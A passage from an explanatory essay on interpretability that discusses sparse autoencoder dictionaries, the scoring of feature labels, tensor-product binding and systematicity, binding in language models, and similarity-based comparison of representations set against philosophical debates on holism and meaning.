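The control suggests that random networks do so well because their activations still depend on the input word. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature for "the", and "active on the word 'the'" accurately describes it. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features in random networks responded to only one or a few words in every layer. A description can therefore be correct and score highly even if the feature isn't something the network learned.

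Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse and put random directions in the dictionary. They kept the network trained and used three kinds of partly random dictionary. In one, the directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move, but only as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. The best of these came close to ordinary dictionaries on four standard tests:

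| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers swap some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A training procedure chooses which features to swap, and with tens of thousands to choose from, it can probably find a useful combination in almost any dictionary.

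The comparison is less damning than it looks in the table. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary dictionary. Training the directions therefore has some benefit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

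### Are they better than simple probes?

In the first-letter experiments, no dictionary feature matched a linear probe. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) also cites results from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Korznikov and colleagues list *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) among the studies that found poor generalisation across tasks.

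This is a good reason to use a probe for a property that researchers can already name and label. It is less of an objection to using dictionaries to discover properties, because nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. On the present evidence, the best use of a dictionary is to suggest ideas, which researchers can then test by collecting labelled examples and using a probe and an intervention. A dictionary is one useful way to divide up a layer's activations, but there is no good evidence that it lists the network's basic units.

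### Writing and scoring labels

A dictionary contains directions but not their meanings, so its features need labels. Because there are usually tens of thousands of features, a language model typically writes the labels.

The standard method for describing a unit and testing the description comes from work on neurons by Steven Bills and colleagues in 2023. GPT-4 read pieces of text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short description of what they had in common. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation for each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Newer methods need less computation because they ask the model only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text activates the feature at all.

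These yes-or-no scores can overstate how well a label fits a feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 90% of each kind, but in ordinary use only 1 text in 200 activates the feature. Among 20,000 texts, the label would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the feature, but it would also wrongly pick out 1,990 of the 19,900 that don't. More than 95% of the texts it picked out would not activate the feature.

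Another weakness is that the labels usually come from the strongest activations. When Kopf and colleagues checked weaker ones, the descriptions fitted less well.

### What goes in and what comes out

A unit's label can describe the input that activates it or its effect on the output. For example, a feature that is active on the word "San" and makes the model more likely to continue with "Francisco" could be labeled "the word 'San'" for its input or "say 'Francisco'" for its effect. One of these labels could be right even if the other were wrong.

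In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) turned each kind of claim into a test. The input claim is that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept. It fails if the neuron is inactive on some of those texts, like the "starts with S" feature on "short", or active on other texts. The output claim is that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept, which one can test by intervening on the neuron. They applied both tests to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

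That result is about early labels for single neurons, but most later evaluations still focused on inputs. Feldhus and Kopf's overview of scoring methods lists ten studies that predict activations from labels and only three that intervene on the unit.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran GPT-2 Small on the names task ("Kristi gave something to") and found fifteen dictionary features that were each much more active for one particular name. Switching off one of them weakened the model's preference for that name, but with all fifteen switched off, the model still got 98% of the answers right. The features explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the rest of the activation probably carried the name as well. The more selective features also tended to have less causal effect, with a correlation of −0.56. This is a small experiment on one old model, but it gives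 a reason not to assume that the most selective feature is the one the network relies on.

### Several labels and new test cases

If a unit responds to several things, a single label will leave something out, so Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, gives each unit several labels. It collects about 1,000 texts that strongly activate the unit, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and has a language model label each group. To check a label, a language model writes ten new texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a new text activates the unit more strongly than a random one, so guessing would score 0.5.

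For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the older single labels scored 0.64. The best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, but the average over all five was 0.65, so some of the improvement must come from choosing the best label after seeing the scores. For dictionary features in a Gemma model, PRISM's best label scored 0.54, below the 0.58 of a rival method with a single label, although Kopf and colleagues write that the best label came out ahead for every model and type of unit.

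Dictionary features got lower scores than neurons, even though the features are supposed to have simpler meanings. The scoring rule may be partly responsible, because it gives no credit for ties and a sparse feature can easily be exactly zero for both texts.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to networks that recognise images. They propose labels for a neuron, use an image generator to make new pictures from each label, and measure how often these pictures strongly activate the neuron. One neuron had two plausible labels. Pictures made from "small round beards" activated it 26% of the time, and pictures made from "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time. Across a larger network, pictures made from their labels activated the matching neurons about 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that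 advantage may come from leaving out neurons without a clear preference and rejecting labels that fail the check.

New pictures improve the test because a label can no longer pass by describing an accident of the original collection. Ji and colleagues call their check an intervention, but it changes the input, not the neuron, so it can't establish an output claim. It also tests only half of the input claim. A neuron that responded to every dog would pass the test for "curly dense coat" if the image generator mostly drew curly-haired dogs. Pictures of near misses, such as smooth-haired dogs and curly-haired sheep, would show whether the neuron responds to dogs or to curly coats.

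## Is the meaning of a complex state built from the meanings of its parts?

A list of the directions in an activation doesn't determine what the activation means if the same directions can be related in different ways. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but describe different events. According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. If a network's states follow this principle, a researcher who has checked the parts and the rule for combining them can work out what any new combination means.

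If the meaning of a complex state is built from the meanings of its parts, researchers would have much less to check. With 100 names, there are 9,900 sentences of the form "X lent Y a book" about two different people. Instead of checking the network's state for each sentence, a researcher could check 100 vectors (lists of numbers) for the names, one vector each for "lender" and "borrower", and the rule for combining them. A new name would add one check instead of 200. This works only if each name contributes the same thing to every sentence and the network always applies the same rule.

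### Why adding the parts isn't enough

The simplest rule is to add the meanings of the parts. Consider "Alice lent Bob the book" and "Bob lent Alice the book". Let Alice = (1, 0) and Bob = (0, 1), and leave out the verb and the book, which are the same in both sentences. Both sentences then give (1, 1). Who lent the book can't be recovered from this sum by any later layer, because addition gives the same result in either order.

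Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by giving each role its own vector as well. The thing that occupies a role is its filler. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arrange the results in a table, or matrix. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. Let lender = (1, 0) and borrower = (0, 1). With a slash between the rows of each matrix, the two sentences become:

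Alice ⊗ lender + Bob ⊗ borrower = [1 0 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 0 1] = [1 0 / 0 1]

Bob ⊗ lender + Alice ⊗ borrower = [0 0 / 1 0] + [0 1 / 0 0] = [0 1 / 1 0]

The matrices differ, and we can recover the lender from either one. To do this, called unbinding, we multiply each row by the lender vector, number by number, and add up the products in that row. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is Alice, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Bob.

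Unbinding becomes harder when the role vectors overlap. If borrower is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for "Alice lent Bob a book" is [1 0 / 0.6 0.8], and unbinding with the lender vector gives (1, 0.6), which is Alice plus some of Bob. Unbinding with (1, −0.75) returns exactly (1, 0), because its dot product is 1 with the lender vector and 0 with the borrower vector. Smolensky proved that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

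If a network has more roles than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Smolensky estimated that with random role vectors in 1,000 dimensions, a structure can hold about 40 bindings before the expected interference is as large as the correct answer. Doubling that number takes about four times as many dimensions. The estimate is conservative because it ignores that some of the errors cancel out.

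### The argument over systematicity

Smolensky began this work in response to a challenge to neural networks as theories of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) pointed out that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, but native speakers never know only one. They thought animals are much the same, since it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

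To explain systematicity, they proposed that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They argued that neural networks leave systematicity unexplained, because someone can build a network that represents one thought and not the other. They said that if a network does have structured parts and operations that respond to the structure, it merely implements the classical theory, in which the mind processes symbols.

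Training could also explain a language model's systematicity, since a model trained on text with names in both positions predicts better if it can handle both. That may explain why a particular model is systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds always are.

They also anticipated the easy fix of using features such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient". With these, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding more specific features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would require about as many features as there are sentences. They cite George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

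Tensor products don't automatically avoid the problem with two events. If Alice lends to Bob and Carol lends to Dan, adding the four bindings gives the same matrix as if Alice had lent to Dan and Carol to Bob. Smolensky noted the same kind of coincidence in two-letter strings, where the representations of "ax" and "by" have the same sum as those of "ay" and "bx". One solution is to bind each whole loan to a further role, such as "first event". But if every vector has 100 numbers, a single binding takes 10,000 and a binding inside another takes a million, so a real network would have to compress these representations.

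Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution for a different reason. Aydede (1997) explains in *Language of Thought* that they counted something as a classical constituent of an expression only if it is present whenever the expression is. The word "Alice" is present in the written sentence, but in Smolensky's network only the final matrix is present, not the vectors that went into it. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that those vectors can't cause anything, so the network's processing can't depend on them.

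I don't find this convincing. A later layer can unbind the lender with the multiplication and addition that layers already do, and its output then depends on who the lender is. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin offer little argument for their claim and that the question is more or less empirical. He also thinks that a network whose processing really responds to structure would count as having a language of thought, whether or not its parts appear separately. For checking what a state means, whether the network responds to the parts matters more than which side can claim the network as an example.

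### Measuring how well the parts fit

In 2019, Jacob Andreas proposed tree reconstruction error, a general measure of compositional structure. To compute it, a researcher specifies how each input is built from parts and chooses a rule for combining the parts' vectors, then searches for the vectors that, when combined, best reproduce the network's actual activations. The error is the remaining distance between the combined vectors and those activations.

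Suppose a network represents a blue square as (1, 1), a red square as (0, 1), a blue circle as (1, 0) and a red circle as (0, 0). Each activation is exactly the sum of a color vector and a shape vector, with blue = (1, 0), square = (0, 1), and zeros for red and circle. If the blue circle were (1, 2) instead, the best additive fit by least squares would miss all four activations by 0.5. From these equal errors, we could tell that addition fails, but not that the blue circle is the exception.

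The result also depends on the choice of rule. An unrestricted rule, like an unrestricted alignment map, would fit any network, so the researcher has to choose a simple rule in advance and test it on combinations that were not used to fit it.

A small error can be misleading too. Suppose a network represents "Alice lent Bob a book" as (1, 1, 0.1) and "Bob lent Alice a book" as (1, 1, −0.1). A plain sum of word vectors can produce (1, 1, 0) for both. The squared error is only 0.5% of each activation's squared length, but the missing component is all that distinguishes the two activations.

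In one of the best-known results, from 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues fitted sums of filler-role products to the activations of recurrent networks. The fit was very good for networks that had learned to reproduce sequences of digits. But for four models trained on ordinary sentences, a role scheme that ignored word order fit nearly as well as more elaborate ones. Those models may have encoded little structure, or the structure may have taken up only a small part of each activation.

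*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the broader hypothesis that network states in general are sums of filler-role products, and derives a range of interpretability methods from it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) allows a further linear transformation of the matrix, so the bindings don't have to align with the network's own units. This flexibility is reasonable, but the choice of roles needs a limit, because a scheme that can give every complete sentence its own role can fit any representation.

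Othello is a good test case because the roles are obvious. An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of 64 squares and three states (empty, mine or yours). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a probe that instead learns 64 vectors for the squares, three for the states, and one linear map from the network's activation to a binding matrix. If this probe reads the board as accurately as an ordinary one, the directions for "mine on E3" and "mine on F5" can be built using the same vector for "mine", and a researcher doesn't need to interpret all 192 directions separately.

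A good fit shows only a correlation, so the next step is to swap one part and leave the others alone. In the loan example, adding (Carol − Alice) ⊗ lender to the state should change the answer to "Who lent the book?" from Alice to Carol, while the answer to "Who borrowed it?" should still be Bob. Both questions are necessary because an intervention that put Carol into every role would also pass the first.

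### How language models keep pairs together

Most experiments of this kind on language models study simple pairs. Researchers might give a model a text stating that Box Z contains coffee and Box M contains a stone, then ask what is in Box Z. A model that represented only which boxes and contents had been mentioned couldn't answer.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models attach an abstract tag, or binding ID, to each item. Box Z and the coffee would both get tag 0, and Box M and the stone would both get tag 1. To answer the question, the model would find the content whose tag matches the box's. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the activations of the two contents, so that each took the other's place in the text. The pairs stayed the same, as one would expect if the tags had moved with the activations, whereas pairing by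 position would have changed them.

Plain sums fail for the two loans, but a tag can still be a vector added to an item's activation, because a language model keeps a separate activation for each word. If the model added all the activations together, the total would contain both boxes, both contents and two copies of each tag, but it would not indicate which contents were in which box.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests how a model might do the matching. In attention, each position has a key, which is compared with queries from other positions, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The paper interprets keys as roles and values as fillers. If a query gives the coffee's key a weight of 0.9 and the stone's 0.1, the result is a mixture of 90% of the coffee's value and 10% of the stone's. The method therefore works best when keys are nearly at right angles to each other and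 attention concentrates on few positions. This reading is plausible, but the arithmetic of attention is the same whether or not a model has learned useful roles.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter test of binding IDs. The researchers compute the model's average activation at the question over many texts that ask about the first entity, and do the same for texts that ask about the second. They then subtract one average from the model's activation and add the other. If the averages contain the binding IDs, the model should give the other entity's attribute. The researchers compute the averages from half of the entities and test on the other half, so success can't depend on the averages storing particular names.

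The test doesn't show whether the model uses an abstract tag or a record of order, since the first tag always belongs to the first pair. A record of order is a serious alternative because *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace of activations that mainly encodes the order of items in the text, whether or not they belong to a pair. Intervening on this subspace changed which items the model paired. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations with texts that name all the boxes first and then list their contents in a different order.

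Models may also use several mechanisms at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) considers three ways to answer "Who loves pie?" from a text such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." A positional mechanism looks up the person in the second group. A lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" to find its partner. A reflexive mechanism points directly to Ann.

All three mechanisms give the same answer on the original text, so the researchers designed swaps that make their answers differ. For example, if they copied the model's state into a text in which Tim is in the second group, Joe loves pie and Ann loves soup, the positional mechanism would favour Tim, the lexical one Joe, and the reflexive one Ann. The researchers built a causal model that mixes the three mechanisms, made the same swaps in it and in the language model, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next word.

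The positional mechanism depends on where in a list the answer lies. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for separating the inputs on which a proposed explanation works from those on which it doesn't. For lists of ten groups in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the positional explanation worked well mainly for the first three groups and the last, and was much less accurate for the six in between. An experiment with two pairs would have missed this, because neither pair is in the middle. So checking the parts and the rule on short lists doesn't show that the same rule holds on long ones.

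A model can also represent the same part differently depending on its role. *Slot Machines* (2026) trained probes for the traits of the entity a model is currently reading about and of the one before it. The direction for "the current entity has this trait" was largely at right angles to the direction for "the previous entity has this trait", so a probe trained only on current entities would mostly miss the same trait in the previous one.

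Tensor products would explain this. If "tall" binds to two different roles, the similarity of the results is

(tall ⊗ current) · (tall ⊗ previous) = (tall · tall)(current · previous)

so it is zero whenever the two role vectors are at right angles, although "tall" is the same in both. But two unrelated features, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-agent" and "John-patient", could be at right angles as well. A researcher could fit one linear map from current-entity directions to previous-entity directions for some traits, then try it on others. If it worked for the new traits, the roles would share their fillers.

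*Slot Machines* also reports limits on how the models use what they store about the previous entity. Several large models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, struggled with a question that required binding, but newer frontier models could answer it. The newer models may use this information more fully or have a different mechanism.

### Idioms, context and missing parts

No simple rule for "kicked" and "bucket" explains why "the man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died. A researcher can list the whole idiom as a single part, but then has to check that the network uses that part only when the phrase is an idiom, not when someone really kicks a bucket.

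Words that seem to change meaning are a larger problem because there are so many. A good book is enjoyable to read, while a good rest leaves you refreshed. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that "good" has the same meaning in both phrases, roughly "satisfying the relevant interest", and that the noun supplies the interest. They treat "chicken" as ambiguous between the animal and the food. Both are sensible ways to preserve the principle, but each makes the specification longer. To check a state for "good", we would have to check whether the network also represents the relevant interest.

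Smolensky accepted more variation. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote his example of finding a vector for "coffee" by comparing a can with coffee to a can without it. Comparing a man with coffee to a man without it would give a different vector. They object that similar meanings aren't enough for reasoning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

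Approximate sameness across contexts might be good enough for a network if the differences are small. Suppose context shifts a score by at most 0.1 at each step of the reasoning, and the answer changes only if the total shift reaches 0.5. Then context can't change the answer within four steps, but it might at five. To rely on this, a researcher needs a limit on the shift that holds in every context, which an average over a sample doesn't provide.

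A network can handle new combinations correctly without a separate vector for each part. Aydede discusses a 1990 experiment in which David Chalmers claimed to show that a network can process sentences according to their structure even though their parts never appear separately. To see how this is possible, suppose a network represents a blue square as (1, 0), a blue circle as (0, 1), and red shapes as (0, 0). The next layer adds the two numbers and treats a total of 1 as blue. If a blue triangle then produces (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 1, so the network gets its colour right.

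No single vector for "blue" appears in all three activations, so reconstruction from parts would do badly here even though the behaviour is perfectly systematic. A researcher who had studied only squares and listed (1, 0) as the vehicle for "blue" would not find it in the circle. The next layer computes the same total for all three blue shapes.

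## Can a state have its meaning only through its relations to all the others?

The activations for the three blue shapes count as "blue" only because the next layer treats them alike. Semantic holism extends this idea to every relation in a system. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) describes it as the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What someone means by "that's a dog" would then depend on what they mean by "that's a lightbulb".

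The main difficulty is that if every relation counts, no two systems share a meaning. Suppose a language model answers that whales are fish, and further training changes the answer to "mammals". We would normally say the model was wrong about whales and is now right. But training adjusts most weights at once, so nearly every state now has slightly different relations to the others. Under strict holism, none of the old contents survived, so the two answers weren't about the same thing. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that holism would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

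One response is to count only some relations as part of a state's meaning. Perhaps "whales are animals" is part of what "whale" means, while "whales appear in *Moby-Dick*" is just a fact about whales. But this requires a principled line between statements that are true because of their meaning and those that are true because of how the world is, and many philosophers since W. V. O. Quine have doubted that anyone can draw one. Another response is to require only similar meanings, rather than identical ones.

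### Churchland's space of faces

Paul Churchland took the second way. He identified concepts with positions in a space, so that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces. Each dimension is a property that affects how alike faces look, such as the width of the nose. Churchland drew three dimensions for simplicity but thought people probably use at least twenty.

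Fodor and Lepore doubt that a theory of meaning can replace sameness with similarity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without a tiger, but noticing the difference is a large part of what minds are for. These examples show that a claim of similarity is useless until someone specifies in what respect two things are similar and how much difference matters. A researcher who specifies both can still use similarity, as with the limit on how far context may shift the meaning of "slower than".

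Their second objection is harder to answer. Distances in a space mean little unless we know what the dimensions stand for. If we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, faces close together in the space would no longer look alike. Two people rarely use the same dimensions. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that my space lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't specify how much our dimensions can differ while our concepts remain similar.

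Another question is what gives the dimensions themselves their content. If they get it from their position in some further space, the same question arises for that space. If the "red" dimension gets its content because red things cause activity along it, then Fodor and Lepore ask why dogs couldn't give the concept of a dog its content in the same direct way. The concept's position in the space would then not be needed to explain its content.

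### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell proposed a way to compare two networks without knowing what any dimension stands for, or even having the same number of dimensions:

1. Give both networks the same m inputs and record each network's activations at one layer.
2. For each network, calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives a table, or distance matrix, with m(m − 1)/2 different entries.
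3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.

If dₓ(i, j) is the distance between inputs i and j in the first network, dᵧ(i, j) is the distance in the second, and a bar marks an average over all pairs, the correlation is

r = Σ (dₓ − d̄ₓ)(dᵧ − d̄ᵧ) / √(Σ (dₓ − d̄ₓ)² · Σ (dᵧ − d̄ᵧ)²)

Suppose the first network has two units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 0) and blue as (3, 4). The second has one unit and represents red as 0, orange as 1 and blue as 3.

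| Pair | Distance in first network | Distance in second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3 | 1 |
| Orange and blue | 4 | 2 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 3 |

In both sets, the distances differ from the set's average by −1, 0 and 1. The top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is √(2 · 2) = 2, so r is 1, the highest possible value. Rotating either space or multiplying all its activations by the same positive number wouldn't change r. Adding a constant to all the distances in a set wouldn't change it either, so two arrangements can have a correlation of 1 and still have different shapes. Here the first is a right-angled triangle and the second is a straight line.

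Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 measurements of coloured samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the measurements in four ways, which they compared to the senses of four species, and trained five networks on each encoding from different random weights. The correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. The correlations between networks trained on different encodings were all above 0.8 for three of the encodings, and somewhat lower when one of the networks used the fourth.

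Some of this agreement existed before training. Two of the encodings were almost perfectly correlated with each other as inputs, so the match between their networks is expected. The third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those two, so its networks ended up more similar to the others than their inputs were. All the networks also learned the same five colour labels, which would push them towards similar groupings.

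Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare brains with models. Nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording, so Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, compare distance matrices, which doesn't require knowing that correspondence.

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Fodor and Lepore disagreed, because Laakso and Cottrell compared dimensions that are units, such as neurons, whereas the original question was about dimensions that stand for properties. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who give rocks the same positions on the dimensions of hardness, colour and weight. One of them also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock agree on the three dimensions they share, but it would be odd to call the concepts similar.

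This example is a problem for Churchland's version, which looks for a smaller space inside a larger one, but less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, which uses every unit. If the belief about animacy affects the activations, it should move rocks nearer to animals, and a researcher could detect that shift by including turtles among the inputs. Fodor and Lepore are right, though, that the step from similar activations to similar contents needs an argument. They point out that a pattern of activity that triggers flight in a small brain might not trigger it when the same neurons are part of a bigger brain. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues likewise warn that matching distances can lead to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms that produce them.

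### Do networks converge on the same geometry?

The worry that no two systems share a meaning would look less serious if large networks all developed the same geometry. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts something like this. The usual test gives 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the accompanying texts to language models, then compares the two sets of activations. Early results suggested that more capable models have more similar activations.

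*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why larger models score higher on similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Several common measures give unrelated activations a positive score, which grows as the number of dimensions increases relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers allow 1,600, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance.

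To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, repeated the whole procedure including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. They then took the score c that only 5% of the shuffled runs would exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the score is below c

With a raw score of 0.40 and a c of 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. But for a measure that compares only each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the geometry as a whole.

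*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network for each model, then counts how many links two models share. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with model size, as it did with the neighbour measure.

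They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. Under a fairly lenient rule, by which a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of the credit, the global score fell to 35% of its original value and the local score to 39%. Stricter rules must lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rules became stricter, which is the more important finding. Models seem to converge on which items belong together, at large scales as well as small ones, and much less on the exact distances.

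Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, report stronger agreement among models that all work on images. They rotated the activations of 21 vision models into a common space, which leaves the distances within each model unchanged. They then took an image's activation in one model and found the nearest activation in another. Among 5,000 new images, this nearest activation belonged to the same image between 64% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance. This test requires only a rough match, because the right image just has to be nearer than the others. The models agreed less on unusual or cluttered pictures than on typical ones.

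*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that untrained models were more similar to each other (CKA 0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). Trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe may explain some of the untrained models' score, so the comparison is worth repeating after calibration. But the result shows that such comparisons also need an untrained baseline.

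Even real convergence has more than one possible cause. Gröger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Raugel and others, who attribute it to shared factors such as the training data. Two models trained on the same encyclopedia would resemble each other even if the encyclopedia contained errors.

### Which one is red?

Suppose a layer has three units and represents red as (1, 0, 0), green as (0, 1, 0) and blue as (0, 0, 1). Every pair of colours is √2 apart, so all six ways of assigning the three labels to the three points fit the distance matrix perfectly. Someone who had only the matrix couldn't work out which point was red.

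Points are easier to match across two networks when their arrangement is irregular. In the earlier example with red, orange and blue, the distances were 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 1, 2 and 3 in the other. Only one of the six ways to pair the points gives a correlation of 1, so a researcher could match the points without knowing which input produced which activation.

That still doesn't make either network's states about colours. Three towns that are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart have the same distance matrix, up to scale, as any accurate map of them. A structure with thousands of points is much less likely to match something by accident, but it can still match more than one thing for good reasons. For example, a language model's activations for colour words could match either the colours or the way people talk about them.

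A small amount of contact with the outside world can settle what the distances leave open. If three colours are equally distant from each other, knowing that one point is the network's response to red things leaves two possible labellings, and identifying a second point settles the third. Relations can also give content to a state with no contact of its own. If a network has seen red and yellow but never orange, a point between them might stand for orange. This is a reasonable reply to Fodor and Lepore's question about dogs, since some states may get their content directly from the world and others from their relations to those states. But it gives up the claim that relations *within* the system are enough to fix meaning. Each point of contact also brings back the disjunction problem, because something has to make it contact with red things rather than with anything that is either red or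 a ripe fruit in dim light.

The similarity experiments also depend on information from outside the networks. Laakso and Cottrell assume that we can label each activation with the stimulus that caused it, and they correlate the distances between activations for the same pairs of stimuli across two networks. The newer studies likewise depend on knowing which text belongs to which picture. Gröger and colleagues shuffle these pairings to get the score that counts as zero.

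### Beliefs as the best interpretation of a whole system

A different kind of holism starts from a system's behaviour in its surroundings. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. If Kurt tends to hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, that is some evidence that the sentence means "it is raining". But Kurt might hold it true by mistake, so the interpreter has to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer an interpretation on which the speaker is mostly right and consistent.

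In a 1974 paper with the same title, David Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person, whom he called Karl, and asked what determines Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He answered, roughly, that they are the ones that best satisfy several constraints at once. For instance, Karl's beliefs should be reasonable given his evidence, and his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires.

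The whole matters because a single action can fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a household robot takes an umbrella to the door. It may believe that it will rain and have the goal of keeping its owner dry, or it may believe that the sun will shine and have the goal of providing shade. If the robot also closes the windows and brings in the washing, the first interpretation explains all three actions, while the second needs extra assumptions for each new one.

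This version avoids the main difficulty with holism. An interpreter looks at the whole system to find its beliefs, but two systems can both believe that it will rain even if their other states are very different. This version also takes the outside world into account from the start. If we swapped "red" and "green" throughout an interpretation of a tomato-sorting robot, the new interpretation would make the robot wrong about nearly every tomato, so charity rules out the swap.

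But an interpreter can be too charitable. The dog-flap network would never be wrong if its state D meant "dog or fox at night", so an interpreter who simply maximised true beliefs would choose that interpretation. Lewis later suggested that interpreters should also favour natural properties, such as being a dog, over artificial combinations. It is hard to say whether this is a fact about meaning or just a preference of interpreters, and two interpretations could still be equally good.

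### What would count as evidence of a belief?

David Chalmers applies this project to AI in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the door is locked". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it 80% likely. Propositional interpretability means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of such attitudes. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", or recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time, as a central challenge.

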